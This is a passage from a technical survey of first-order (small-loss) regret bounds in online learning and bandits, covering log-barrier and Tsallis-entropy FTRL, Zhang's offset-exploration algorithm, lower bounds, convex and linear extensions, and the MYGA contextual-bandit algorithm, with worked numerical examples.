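The penalty Ψ discourages extreme distributions, so one noisy estimate cannot change the learner's choices too much. Hedge uses the negative entropy, Σₐ x(a)·ln x(a). The log barrier is Σₐ ln(1/x(a)), which goes to infinity as any probability approaches zero.

In a typical FTRL analysis, the error in one round is about η times the squared estimate divided by the curvature of the penalty, meaning its second derivative. For entropy the curvature in x(a) is 1/x(a), so the error is η·x(a)·ℓ̂(a)², the expression that caused the trouble above. For the log barrier the curvature is 1/x(a)², and the error becomes

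η·x(aₜ)²·(ℓₜ(aₜ)/x(aₜ))² = η·ℓₜ(aₜ)².

The probability no longer appears in the error. Since losses are at most 1, each round's error is at most η·ℓₜ(aₜ), and summing over rounds gives η times the learner's total loss.

The drawback is the size of the penalty. The best fixed action puts probability zero on all the others, where the log barrier is infinite. The proof therefore compares the learner with a distribution that gives each of the other actions probability 1/(A·T). This adds at most 1 to the total loss, but each of these small probabilities adds ln(A·T) to the barrier. In the path-length analysis described earlier, Zhang bounds the resulting penalty term by a multiple of A·log(A·T)/η. Up to constants,

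L − L* ≤ A·log(A·T)/η + η·L,

and with the best η the self-bounding step gives regret of order √(A·L*·log(A·T)) + A·log(A·T).

For A = 10, L* = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, the leading expression is about 401 without constants, compared with 152 for GREEN's. The same author's later paper, *Achieving Minimax-Optimal First-Order and Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret Simultaneously…* (Zhang, 2026), credits first-order bounds of this type to Foster and colleagues (2016), who tuned the learning rate using L*, and to Wei and Luo (2018).

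### Is the logarithm necessary?

Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove a lower bound of √(α·A·T)/27 on the regret for sequences with L* ≤ αT, with no logarithmic factor. Their proof makes the earlier estimation-error argument precise. The learner must find the one action that loses with probability α among others that lose with probability α + ε, where ε = ½·√(α(1 − α)·A/T).

Suppose first that there is no good action and all of them lose with probability α + ε. The learner then plays a randomly chosen action T/A times on average. Each play gives little information about whether that action is the good one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two distributions apart, is at most ε²/(α(1 − α)) per play, and this adds up to 1/4 over T/A plays. By Pinsker's inequality, which converts divergence into a difference in probabilities, making the action good can raise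 the share of rounds in which the learner plays it by at most 1/4 on average. The learner therefore plays the good action in at most 1/A + 1/4 of the rounds, and so at most 3/4. In the other rounds it loses ε more than necessary, so its regret is at least εT/4 = √(α(1 − α)·A·T)/8.

The coin flips could by chance make L* larger than αT. To rule this out, Gerchinovitz and Lattimore use α/2 in place of α, which is part of the reason the constant drops from 1/8 to 1/27. Their theorem also requires αT to be at least about 7.1·ln(32T), which is about 123 when T is one million, so it does not cover the smallest values of L*.

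The regret bounds of the known algorithms therefore exceeded the lower bound by a factor of √(log A) or √(log T). Audibert and Bubeck had removed the corresponding factor from the worst-case bound in 2009. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *First-Order Bayesian Regret Analysis of Thompson Sampling* that some learner achieves a first-order bound without the logarithmic factor, but their proof does not construct the learner.

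The analysis starts with a learner that knows a prior, a probability distribution over entire loss sequences. Thompson sampling plays each action with its current probability of being the best over the whole game. In the full-information case, the squared regret in a round is at most twice the product of the learner's expected loss and the information it gains about the best action. The total information gained cannot exceed the entropy of the prior distribution of the best action, which is at most ln N for N experts. Summing over rounds gives regret of at most √(2·L·ln N), and the self-bounding step replaces L with L*.

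For bandits, Bubeck and Sellke use a version that, like GREEN, never plays actions of very small probability. If the learner knows a number K that is at least L*, its expected regret under any prior is of order

√(A·K) + A·(log K)².

A minimax theorem then shows that if every prior has a learner whose expected regret is within a given bound, a single randomised learner meets that bound on every loss sequence. The theorem gives no practical way to find this learner, and Zhang notes that the argument also requires knowing K and T in advance. With ten actions, and ignoring constants, the additive term exceeds the leading term until K reaches about 230,000.

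Thompson sampling is no substitute when an adversary chooses the losses, because it needs a prior over them. Even with the correct prior, the bound holds only on average. For some priors, regret is proportional to T in a constant fraction of runs, and equally large negative regret in other runs offsets it in the average.

### Zhang's algorithm

In October 2026 Zhang gave the first explicit and efficient algorithm with regret of order √(A·L*) + A. The closest earlier algorithm, by Pogodin and Lattimore (2019), combined a worst-case bound of √(A·T) with a first-order term of √(A·L*)·log T, or √(A·L*·log T) if the learner knows T.

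Zhang uses the negative ½-Tsallis entropy, −2·Σₐ √x(a), a penalty between entropy and the log barrier. The table compares the three penalties, omitting constant factors, for a learner that samples actions directly from x and uses unbiased loss estimates.

| Penalty | Size of penalty term | Expected error per round | Error ÷ learner's loss if only action a loses 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | (log A)/η | η·Σₐ ℓ(a)² | η/x(a) |
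| ½-Tsallis | √A/η | η·Σₐ √x(a)·ℓ(a)² | η/√x(a) |
| Log barrier | A·log(A·T)/η | η·Σₐ x(a)·ℓ(a)² | η |

Since Σₐ √x(a) is at most √A, the Tsallis row gives the optimal worst-case bound √(A·T) with no logarithm. But its error can still be far larger than the learner's loss when an improbable action loses. Zhang removes this mismatch by using x only to update the algorithm and playing from a slightly different distribution q. Define an offset for each action,

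ρ(a) = 2η·√x(a).

The learner plays action a with probability

q(a) = max{x(a)/Z − 2ρ(a), 0},

where Z is the number between 0 and 1 that makes these probabilities add up to 1. After playing aₜ it uses the estimate ℓₜ(aₜ)/(q(aₜ) + ρ(aₜ)) for that action and 0 for the others. This is implicit exploration with an offset that depends on the action. Zhang calls the equation for Z a fixed point because it ties the played probabilities to an estimator that has those same probabilities in its denominator. Raising Z lowers the sum of the q(a), so a learner can find Z by repeatedly halving an interval.

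The subtraction takes away a larger share of small probabilities than of large ones, and some actions drop out entirely. Its exact size comes from the proof. The FTRL analysis limits the total over rounds and actions of x(a)·ℓ̂(a) − η·x(a)^(3/2)·ℓ̂(a)², so the proof has to relate this quantity to the learner's loss. Because ℓ(a)² ≤ ℓ(a), its expected value for action a is at least

q(a)·ℓ(a)·[x(a)/(q(a) + ρ(a)) − η·x(a)^(3/2)/(q(a) + ρ(a))²].

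The first fraction reflects the bias of the estimate and the second its variance. For any d ≥ 2c > 0, 1/d − c/d² is at least 1/(d + 2c). With d = q(a) + ρ(a) and c = η·√x(a), this means the bracket is at least x(a)/(q(a) + 2ρ(a)). By the sampling rule, this ratio equals Z for every action with positive probability. The expected value is therefore at least Z·q(a)·ℓ(a), so bias and variance together account for at most a fraction 1 − Z of the learner's loss.

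This fraction is at most 4η·√A, so for a fixed learning rate

L − L* ≤ 2√A/η + 4η·√A·L.

The inequality has the same form as Hedge's under full information, and η of about 1/√(A + L*) would give the desired bound. Since the learner does not know L*, Zhang sets

ηₜ = 1/√(A + the learner's total loss before round t).

A bandit learner always knows its own past loss. Tracking the constants in the proof gives expected regret of at most 14·√(A·(A + L)). The self-bounding step then gives a bound of order √(A·L*) + A, and the learner doesn't need to know L* or T.

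The constants are large. With A = 10 and L* = 1,000, solving this inequality gives a regret bound of about 2,690, which is no better than FPL-TRIX's leading term. At L* = 100,000, the bound is about 15,000, compared with about 23,600 for FPL-TRIX's leading term. If L* = 0, regret stays below about 1,970 however long the game lasts, whereas the additive terms in most earlier bounds grow with log T. A learner that knew L* = 0 could discard each action after its first loss, so its total loss would be at most 9.

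### One round with three actions

Suppose A = 3 and the learner's total loss so far is 397, so η = 1/√400 = 0.05. Suppose also that the estimated total losses of actions 2 and 3 are higher than action 1's by about 25 and about 178, respectively. Minimising estimated loss plus penalty then gives x = (0.81, 0.18, 0.01).

The amounts to subtract, 2ρ(a) = 0.2·√x(a), are 0.18, 0.085 and 0.02. If action 3 drops out, the other two probabilities add up to 1 when

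(0.81 + 0.18)/Z − (0.18 + 0.085) = 1,

so Z ≈ 0.783. Action 3 does drop out, because 0.01/0.783 ≈ 0.013 is less than 0.02.

| Action | x(a) | 2ρ(a) | q(a) | Estimate if played with loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.180 | 0.855 | 1.06 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.085 | 0.145 | 5.33 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0 | not played |

If the learner played directly from x, it would choose action 3 about once in a hundred rounds, and a loss of 1 would then produce an estimate of 100. Under the new rule, no estimate in this round can exceed 5.33. For action 2, the unbiased estimate of a loss of 1 would be 1/0.145 ≈ 6.9, but the new rule gives 5.33, so the action's losses enter the totals at about 77 per cent of their true size on average.

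The bracket from the proof is about 0.82 for action 1 and 0.85 for action 2, both above Z. The fraction of the learner's loss dropped in the proof is 1 − Z ≈ 0.22, within the general limit of 4η·√A ≈ 0.35. If the learner plays action 2 and loses 1, the next learning rate is 1/√401 ≈ 0.0499. If it loses nothing, the estimates and learning rate stay the same.

### Logarithmic regret when losses are random

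An algorithm designed for adversarial losses may learn too slowly when losses are stochastic, where regret of order log T is possible. A best-of-both-worlds guarantee covers both regimes with a single algorithm that does not take the regime as input. Zhang traces this line of work to Bubeck and Slivkins (2012). Zimmert and Seldin (2021) showed that FTRL with the ½-Tsallis entropy achieves √(A·T) regret in the adversarial regime and, in the stochastic regime, the sum of (log T)/Δ(a) over suboptimal actions, where Δ(a) is the gap of action a.

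Zhang's algorithm keeps this second guarantee, provided that one action is strictly the best. In the stochastic regime, regret is the sum over suboptimal actions of Δ(a) times the expected number of plays. A refined version of the FTRL analysis bounds regret, up to constants and smaller terms, by

E[Σₜ Σₐ ηₜ·mₜ·√qₜ(a)],

where mₜ is the learner's expected loss in round t and the inner sum leaves out the best action. The omission is crucial, because the best action's probability approaches 1 and its term would stay large in every round.

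By the AM-GM inequality, each term is at most a small multiple of Δ(a)·qₜ(a) plus a multiple of ηₜ²·mₜ/Δ(a). Summed over rounds, the Δ(a)·qₜ(a) parts are a fraction of the regret, which the proof moves to the left-hand side. The learning rate that gives the first-order bound has ηₜ² = 1/(A + the loss so far), so the sum of ηₜ²·mₜ grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, and its expected value is at most 2·log T.

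Suppose that the best of ten actions loses in 0.1 per cent of rounds and the others lose in half of them. After a million rounds, the sum of (log T)/Δ(a) is about 249, while √(A·L*) is 100. Ignoring constants, the sum is smaller only after about eight million rounds. The constant in Zhang's proof is over 2,000, so at a million rounds the logarithmic bound exceeds the maximum possible regret.

The logarithmic guarantee also compares the learner with the action that has the lowest expected loss, which may not be the action that is best in hindsight. If several actions tie for the lowest expected loss, one will do better than the others by luck, and Neu notes that even a learner that always plays an optimal action can then have expected regret of order √L* against it. Both of Zhang's theorems concern averages over the learner's random choices, and Zhang leaves high-probability versions to future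 work. Lee and colleagues had already proved high-probability bounds of this general kind for other algorithms.

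## Do first-order bounds extend to convex, linear and combinatorial decisions?

Hedge and the bandit algorithms keep a running total for every action. This is impossible if a decision is a point in a continuous set, and impractical if it is one of billions of routes through a network. The learner then has to use the structure of the losses to infer from one decision how others would have done.

In online convex optimisation, the learner picks a point wₜ from a bounded convex set in d dimensions and suffers loss fₜ(wₜ), where fₜ is a convex function that the environment chooses. The learner then sees at least the gradient of fₜ at wₜ. For example, w could hold the weights of a linear forecast and fₜ(w) the squared error of that forecast on day t. L* is the total loss of the best single point in the set.

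### Smooth losses

Projected gradient descent takes a step of η times the gradient gₜ downhill, then returns to the nearest allowed point if it has left the set. If the best fixed point lies at distance D from the starting point, regret is at most

D²/(2η) + (η/2)·Σₜ ‖gₜ‖².

If no gradient is longer than G, the best η gives the worst-case bound D·G·√T. *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss* (Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari, 2010) derives a first-order bound from the fact that a smooth, non-negative function cannot be steep where it is small.

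A function is β-smooth if its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. Suppose that its slope at w is s. Moving downhill, the slope needs a distance of at least s/β to reach zero, and the function falls by at least s²/(2β) on the way. Since it cannot fall below zero, f(w) must be at least s²/(2β), so

‖∇f(w)‖² ≤ 2β·f(w).

Srebro and colleagues prove this with 4 in place of 2. With the constant 2, the sum of squared gradients is at most 2β times the learner's total loss L, so regret is at most D²/(2η) + ηβL. This has the same form as Hedge's bound, so the self-bounding step gives a bound of order D·√(β·L*) + β·D².

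Suppose the loss is squared error, weights and features have length at most 1, and outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Then β is 2, D is at most 1 and gradients can be as long as 4. Over 10,000 rounds, the worst-case bound is 400, while the first-order bound is about 16 if L* = 50 and 4 if L* = 0. The step size in Srebro and colleagues' theorem depends on an upper bound for L*, but Sakaue describes a later variant that sets the step size from the observed gradients and needs neither L* nor T.

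The absolute error |w·x − y| is not smooth, because its slope stays the same right up to the minimum. Without smoothness, a first-order bound must grow with the dimension, as a variant of an example by Srebro and colleagues shows. The example has T rounds and 2T features, and one randomly chosen feature is active in each round. The outcome is 1/√(2T) or −1/√(2T), depending on a coin flipped in advance for each feature. Some weight vector of length 1 predicts every outcome exactly, so L* = 0. But in each round the active feature is new with probability at least 1/2, and the learner's expected loss is then at least 1/√(2T). Its expected regret over all rounds is therefore at least √(T/8), or about 35 for T = 10,000.

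### Losses that can be negative

When the learner picks a point x in the unit ball and suffers the linear loss ⟨θₜ, x⟩, where θₜ has length at most 1, the loss can be as low as −1. L* can then be negative, which leaves √L* undefined. Adding 1 to every loss would fix the sign, but L* could then be close to T even on easy sequences. A better fix is to subtract the lowest loss available in each round, as Hedge does automatically for experts. Λ* denotes the total of these shifted losses at the best fixed point.

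For linear losses on the ball, the lowest loss in round t is −‖θₜ‖, so

Λ* = Σₜ ‖θₜ‖ − ‖Σₜ θₜ‖.

For 100 loss vectors of length 1, Λ* is 0 if they all point the same way, about 29 if half point north and half point east, and 100 if half point north and half point south.

The gradient-descent bound for smooth losses does not hold if L* is replaced by Λ*. A linear function has β = 0, so the new bound would be zero, but a learner that must pick a point in [−1, 1] before seeing whether the loss is w or −w can have a regret of 1 after one round. *Small Gradient Norm Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) rules out the substitution and instead bounds regret by βD² plus a multiple of D times the square root of the sum of squared gradient norms at the best fixed point. If all the losses have their unconstrained minimum at the same allowed point, only βD² remains. If every loss is w on [0,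 1], however, the best point is 0, where the slope is 1 in every round, so the bound grows with √T although Λ* = 0.

Mayo settles the rate for linear losses on ℓp balls, the sets of points with Σᵢ |xᵢ|^p ≤ 1, for any fixed p from 2 upwards. The ordinary ball has p = 2, and larger values bring the set closer to a cube. With losses scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the best achievable regret is of order

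1 + min{Λ*^(1−1/p), d^(1/2−1/p)·√Λ*}.

For p = 2, this is 1 + √Λ* in any dimension. For larger p, the first expression is smaller until Λ* reaches d. The lower bound uses losses with random signs. If each of n rounds puts such a loss on a new coordinate, the learner's expected loss is zero, while the best fixed point gains n^(1−1/p). Once every coordinate has been used, later rounds must reuse them, and the losses on each one sum to about √(n/d) in magnitude, which gives the second expression.

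Mayo's algorithm for the first expression takes the best fixed point so far and shrinks it towards the centre, by less as the evidence for it grows. To see why this works for p = 2, let the learner's point be at distance ρ from the centre, and let ω be 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its direction and the best direction for the current loss. The learner's shifted loss is then

‖θₜ‖·[(1 − ρ) + ρω].

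A learner near the centre pays through the first term, and a learner facing the wrong way pays through the second. Mayo proves that the error in a round is at most 5/(2c) times this shifted loss, where c is the strength of the penalty, and the penalty itself costs at most c. Regret R therefore satisfies

R ≤ c + (5/(2c))·(Λ* + R),

and choosing c well gives a leading term of about √(10·Λ*). The learner can tune c from its own shifted loss, but the proved constant then rises to 71, and the bound is smaller than Λ* only when Λ* exceeds about 5,200. For p above 2, the algorithm adds a quadratic penalty when its shifted loss becomes large, and it makes this switch at most once.

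### Convex losses without smoothness

Many worst-case proofs reduce convex losses to linear ones. If gₜ is a subgradient of fₜ at wₜ, meaning the slope of a line that touches fₜ there and never rises above it, then fₜ(wₜ) − fₜ(u) ≤ ⟨gₜ, wₜ − u⟩ for every point u. An algorithm with low regret on the linear losses ⟨gₜ, w⟩ therefore has low regret on the convex losses fₜ.

This reduction can lose a small-loss bound. In Sakaue's example, every loss is |w| on [−1, 1]. The point 0 minimizes the loss in every round, so Λ* = 0. Suppose the learner stays at 0 and sees linear losses whose slopes alternate between 1 and −1. Each linear loss has its minimum of −1 at an end of the interval, so shifting that minimum to 0 raises the loss at 0 to 1. Every fixed point then has a total shifted linear loss of T. The linear bound therefore grows with √T, even though the learner's original loss is 0 in every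 round.

Sakaue avoids the problem by counting only the rounds in which the linear approximation ranks u below the learner's own point:

N(u) = Σₜ max{⟨gₜ, u − wₜ⟩, 0}.

By convexity, each term is at most max{0, fₜ(u) − fₜ(wₜ)}, so N(u) never exceeds u's total shifted loss. In the example, N(0) = 0 because the loss never slopes upward from the learner's point towards 0.

The algorithm is a form of FTRL that adds a quadratic penalty along the direction of each new gradient. These penalties stabilise the learner, but old ones would keep slowing it down after it has moved elsewhere. Sakaue adapts a device from Gupta and colleagues called revocation: once the learner has moved far enough along a penalty's direction, the algorithm replaces the quadratic with its tangent at the current point. The slope there stays the same, but the curvature disappears. On the unit ball, with gradients of length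 at most 1 and a fixed parameter ε between 0 and 1, regret is at most

20·⌈√d⌉/ε + 2ε·Λ*.

The best ε depends on Λ*, so the full algorithm mixes the predictions of learners with ε = 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Its regret is of order √d + d^(1/4)·√Λ*, with no dependence on T. Sakaue proves matching lower bounds for ℓp balls with any p from 1 to infinity and for the probability simplex. On the simplex, the rate is log d + √(Λ*·log d), the same as for Hedge with d experts.

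This optimality result assumes an unlimited number of rounds. Gradient descent on the unit ball guarantees regret of at most √T in any dimension, so the new rate is smaller only if Λ* is below about T/√d. The constants in the fixed-ε bound lower this threshold to about T/(160·√d), or 625 for d = 100 and T = 1,000,000.

The bound is most useful when Λ* is zero and the game is long. In contextual search, a learner predicts the inner product of a context with an unknown vector and learns only whether the prediction was too high or too low. That bit determines a subgradient of the absolute error, and the true vector has zero error in every round, so the total error is of order √d regardless of the number of rounds. If each bit is wrong with probability q < 1/2, Sakaue's algorithm still has expected total error of order √d/(1 − 2q)², whereas the previous bound grew with the 25th power of d.

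### Losses in random order

*From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model* (Sakaue and Yoshida, 2026) also drops convexity, but it assumes a weaker adversary, who chooses the set of losses and not their order. After each round, the learner runs an offline approximation algorithm on all the data so far and plays its output. A more accurate algorithm is usually more sensitive to individual data points. Average sensitivity measures how much the distribution of the output changes, on average, when one randomly chosen data point is removed.

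If an algorithm's solutions have loss at most (1 + ε) times the optimum and its sensitivity after t rounds is of order φ(ε)/t, regret is roughly ε·L* + φ(ε), up to logarithms. For φ(ε) = 1/ε³, the best choice of ε gives regret of about L*^(3/4). This is a weaker kind of small-loss bound, since the exponent is above 1/2. It applies to problems such as online k-means clustering, where the learner maintains k cluster centres as data arrive.

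For some problems, Sakaue's later bound is better than the random-order bound, even though it allows an adversary to choose the order. One example is submodular minimisation, where the learner picks a subset of n items and the loss from adding an item never grows as the subset gets larger. The random-order bound is of order n³ + (n·L*)^(3/4), and the later one is of order n + √(n·L*). For n = 10 and L* = 10,000, these expressions are about 6,600 and 330.

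### Choosing combinations of parts

In a combinatorial problem, each action combines up to m of d parts, such as the road links that make up a route. Under semi-bandit feedback, the learner sees the loss of every part it uses. Neu's algorithm FPL-TRIX has expected regret of order m·√(d·L*·log(d/m)) when an oblivious adversary sets the losses.

As with ordinary bandits, the bounded perturbations keep every part's estimated total loss from rising far above that of the best combination. The learner never has to list the combinations, because it perturbs the estimated loss of each part and solves one optimisation problem, such as finding a shortest path.

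But L* now sums the losses of as many as m parts per round, so it can reach mT. The best worst-case rate is √(m·d·T), and Neu's leading term improves on it only if L* is below about T/m. Neu's bound also has a lower-order term of m²·d, apart from logarithms. With 100 links and routes of up to ten links, that term is 10,000, and the leading term exceeds it only when L* is above about 10,000.

Graph feedback lies between bandit feedback and full information. A graph connects the actions, and playing one reveals its neighbours' losses as well as its own. The learner can divide an observed loss by the probability of seeing it. This may be much larger than the probability of playing that action, which makes the estimates less noisy. Lykouris and colleagues obtained small-loss bounds for this setting in 2018. Sakaue and Yoshida describe the method as combining a bound on approximate regret with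 a doubling trick. Approximate regret compares the learner's loss with (1 + ε)·L* instead of L*. If the learner's loss is at most (1 + ε)·L* + C/ε, then setting ε = √(C/L*) gives regret of at most 2·√(C·L*).

### Linear bandits

A linear bandit learner picks a vector a from a set of actions in d dimensions and sees only the loss ⟨ℓₜ, a⟩. If the actions are routes, it sees the total travel time but not the time on each link. In *Tight First- and Second-Order Regret Bounds for Adversarial Linear Bandits*, Ito, Hirahara and colleagues (2020) achieve regret of order d·√L* for non-negative losses, up to logarithmic factors, and give a matching lower bound.

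Their algorithm runs exponential weights over the convex hull of the action set. It draws a point x, plays a random action whose mean is x, and estimates the whole loss vector as

ℓ̂ₜ = ⟨ℓₜ, aₜ⟩·S⁻¹x, where S = E[x·xᵀ].

This estimate is unbiased but can be huge if x lies in a direction that the distribution rarely reaches. Earlier algorithms limited its size by exploring in a fraction of about d/√T of the rounds, which alone can add d·√T to the regret. Ito and colleagues instead redraw any x that is too extreme relative to S. The weights form a log-concave distribution, which has thin tails, so this truncation barely changes the learner's behaviour. The resulting error depends on the sum of the learner's squared losses. For losses between 0 and 1, this sum is at most L, so the self-bounding step gives a first-order bound.

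The explicit constants are very large. The factor in front of the square root in their basic theorem is 32·d·log T·log(10dT), or about 81,000 for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. For these values, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret even if L* = 0. For an ordinary bandit, where d = A, the rate is also √A times worse than that of algorithms designed for ordinary bandits.

### Linear losses with contexts

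In one version of the linear contextual bandit, the learner sees a context vector with d entries, and each of A actions has its own loss vector, which can change arbitrarily between rounds. Olkhovskaya, Mayo and colleagues (2023), in *First- and Second-Order Bounds for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits*, use truncated exponential weights to prove regret of order A·√(d·L*), up to logarithms. They assume that the context distribution is known to the learner and has a log-concave density, which rules out contexts that record, for example, a user's country, but allows Gaussian ones. Kuroki, Rumi and colleagues, in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove a slightly larger rate of d·A·√L* for adversarial losses. Their algorithm also achieves polylogarithmic regret when the losses are stochastic.

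van Erven, Mayo and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction*, remove the condition on the density. In their version, each round's context is a set of available action vectors, drawn from a fixed distribution, and one arbitrary loss vector θₜ applies to all of them. Averaging a policy's choice over all contexts gives a single vector, its mean action, and the policy's expected loss is the inner product of that vector with θₜ. The contextual problem is therefore a linear bandit whose actions are the mean actions of policies. When the linear bandit algorithm proposes a mean action, the learner breaks it down into a mixture of simple policies, draws one and applies it to the current context.

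The learner does not know the set of mean actions and has to estimate it from sample contexts. Van Erven and colleagues obtain regret of order d·√L*, up to logarithms, but they need a simulator that supplies about d³·T² contexts, or 10¹⁵ for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000. Without a simulator, the learner can use only the contexts from past rounds, so the sampling error after t rounds is of order 1/√t. These errors add up to about √T even if L* is small. Whether a first-order bound is possible without the simulator is an open question. These results compare the learner with linear policies; general policy classes need other methods.

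### Learning across a network

Qiu, Zhang and Cesa-Bianchi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Distributed Adversarial Bandits*, consider M agents who each play a bandit with the same A actions but different losses. Each agent sees only its own loss and exchanges messages with its neighbours, yet its regret depends on the average loss over the whole network. If L* is the best action's total average loss, each agent's regret is of order

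√(ρ^(−1/2)·L*) + √(A·L*/M) + ρ^(−1/2) + A/M,

up to logarithms. The spectral gap ρ measures how quickly repeated averaging between neighbours spreads information through the network.

Qiu and colleagues divide time into blocks of length about ρ^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms. During a block, each agent keeps its distribution fixed while the network averages the estimates from the previous block. If agents instead updated their choices in every round, they would act on noisy estimates that had not yet spread through the network. The blocks turn the problem into a bandit with feedback delayed by one block, for which FTRL with a penalty combining entropy and the log barrier has a first-order bound.

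Communication can add more to the regret bound than exploration. In a ring of 100 agents who average equally with their two neighbours, ρ is about 0.0013 and ρ^(−1/2) is about 28. With ten actions, A/M is 0.1.

The next table compares leading terms without constants or logarithms and gives the value of L* or Λ* below which the first-order term is smaller. The first three rows are for the unit ball.

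| Problem | First-order | Worst-case | Smaller if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth convex losses | √L* | √T | L* < T |
| Linear losses | √Λ* | √T | Λ* < T |
| Any convex losses | d^(1/4)·√Λ* | √T | Λ* < T/√d |
| Semi-bandits | m·√(d·L*) | √(m·d·T) | L* < T/m |
| Linear bandits | d·√L* | d·√T | L* < T |
| Contexts with log-concave density | A·√(d·L*) | √(A·d·T) | L* < T/A |
| Contexts from a simulator | d·√L* | d·√T | L* < T |
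| Networked agents | √((ρ^(−1/2) + A/M)·L*) | √((ρ^(−1/2) + A/M)·T) | L* < T |

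## Can a learner that uses context get first-order regret efficiently?

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information xₜ, called the context, before it chooses one of A actions. A news site, for example, may know a visitor's location and reading history when it picks one of ten headlines. A policy π assigns an action π(x) to every context x, and the learner competes with the best of N given policies:

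regret = Σₜ ℓₜ(aₜ) − min_π Σₜ ℓₜ(π(xₜ)).

The second sum, including the minimum, is L*. The policies may be linear rules, as in the linear contextual bandits above, or any other kind, such as decision trees or neural networks. The learner still sees only the loss of the action it took.

Treating each policy as an action of an ordinary bandit gives regret that grows with √N. The Exp4 algorithm improves on this by using each observed loss to evaluate every policy that recommended the action played. It keeps an exponential weight for each policy and plays an action with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it. Its worst-case regret is of order √(A·T·log N). For A = 10, N = 1,000 and T = 1,000,000, this is about 8,300, ignoring constants, compared with 31,600 for √(N·T).

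In *Open Problem*, Agarwal, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2017) asked two questions about replacing T with L* in such a bound. The first was whether any algorithm has regret of order A·√L*·log N, up to logarithmic factors. The second was whether an efficient algorithm can achieve L*^(2/3) times a polynomial in A and log N. An efficient algorithm here never lists the policies and can search them only by calling an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of contexts with a loss for every action and finds the policy with the smallest total loss. Agarwal and colleagues already had an inefficient algorithm with the 2/3 exponent and, according to Foster and Krishnamurthy, showed that many common algorithms do not achieve a first-order bound.

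### Why the remedies for ordinary bandits fail

The analyses of Exp3 and Exp4 produce the same error term, (η/2)·E[Σₜ Σₐ ℓₜ(a)²]. In an ordinary bandit, GREEN's threshold controls this term by stopping the estimated total losses of bad actions from growing. With policies, an action's probability depends on which policies recommend it in the current context, so the action can have almost no probability in one round and most of it in the next. There is therefore no running total for each action that the threshold could stop from growing.

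Suppose there are 1,000 policies and two actions. In every round, 990 policies recommend action 1, which loses nothing, and ten recommend action 2, which loses 1. The group of ten rotates, so each policy loses once every 100 rounds. After a million rounds, each policy has lost 10,000, so L* = 10,000. If the weights stay roughly equal, as the policies' losses do, the learner plays action 2 with probability about 0.01 and also loses about 10,000. But the sum in the error term includes the full loss of action 2 in every round, so it comes to 1,000,000, which is 100 times the learner's loss.

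A threshold γ still helps a little. Any action that the learner might play has a probability of at least γ, so the sum is at most L/γ, where L is the learner's expected total loss. Moving the probability of excluded actions elsewhere costs up to about A·γ·L. Up to constants, regret is then at most

(log N)/η + η·L/γ + A·γ·L,

and the best choice of η and γ gives (A·log N)^(1/3)·L*^(2/3). Allen-Zhu and colleagues point out that plain thresholding leads to this exponent. With A = 10, N = 1,000 and L* = 100,000, the expression is about 8,800, while √(A·L*·log N) is about 2,600.

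The log barrier would restore the √L* dependence, but the learner would have to apply it to the policies. Each policy adds its own term to the penalty, so regret would again grow with √N instead of √(log N).

### Majority and minority actions

Allen-Zhu and colleagues answered the first question in 2018 with an algorithm called MYGA. In each round, it takes a weighted average of the policies' recommendations, which gives each action a probability, and sorts the actions from most to least probable. The majority actions are those at the top of the list, taken in order until their probabilities sum to at least half. The rest are the minority actions.

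Truncation at a threshold s sets the probability of every minority action at or below s to zero and divides the removed probability among the majority actions in proportion to their current probabilities. With probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, action 1 is the only majority action. Truncation at 0.10 removes the last two actions and raises the probability of action 1 to 0.75.

MYGA lets the learner find the right threshold by treating truncation as advice. It adds an auxiliary policy for every multiple of 1/(2T) between a minimum threshold γ and 1/2, or about T policies. Each one recommends the learner's own mixture, truncated at its threshold, and gains or loses weight like any other policy. In the example with rotating groups, the auxiliary policy with threshold 1/2 always plays action 1 and never incurs a loss. Weight therefore shifts towards it, and the learner incurs a much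 smaller loss than any of the 1,000 original policies.

The proof is simplest with two actions. Let M be the total loss of the majority action, and let m be the total loss of the minority action in the rounds when the learner might have played it. The sum in the error term is at most M + m. The learner plays the majority action at least half the time, so M is at most 2L. Only m can be much larger than the learner's loss.

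If m is larger than M, then some threshold s would have reduced the learner's loss by at least γ·(m − M). For example, if the minority action has the same probability q > γ in every round, moving that probability to the majority action saves q·(m − M). Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove the same inequality for probabilities that vary between rounds, up to a small rounding error.

The learner cannot have missed a large saving, though, because it has low regret against every auxiliary policy. The standard analysis of Exp4 limits the saving to the order of

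log(N·T)/η + η·(M + m) + γ·L.

Comparing this with γ·(m − M), and choosing γ as a suitable multiple of η, moves the term with m to the left-hand side. What remains is that η·m is at most of order log(N·T)/η + η·L. The error is again proportional to the learner's own loss, and the self-bounding step gives regret of order

√(A·L*·log(N·T)) + A·log(N·T).

This bound is better than the one sought in the 2017 question, which had A and log N outside the square root. For A = 10, N = 1,000, T = 1,000,000 and L* = 1,000, the two terms are about 455 and 207, ignoring constants, compared with 8,300 for Exp4. The learning rate in the theorem depends on an upper bound for L*.

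The definition of the auxiliary policies is circular because they truncate a mixture that includes their own recommendations. With two actions, the definition reduces to an equation x = F(x), where x is the probability of the minority action. F never decreases and maps the interval from 0 to 1/2 into itself, so a solution always exists. For A actions, Allen-Zhu and colleagues give a procedure that finds the mixture in about A·T operations per round, or ten million in the example.

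The larger obstacle is that MYGA needs a weight for every policy. If each policy is a lookup table that assigns one of ten actions to each of 100 contexts, there are 10¹⁰⁰ policies. That number is harmless in the regret bound, where log N is only about 230, but no computer can store that many weights. The answer to the first question therefore left the second open.

### Why least squares misses the first-order rate

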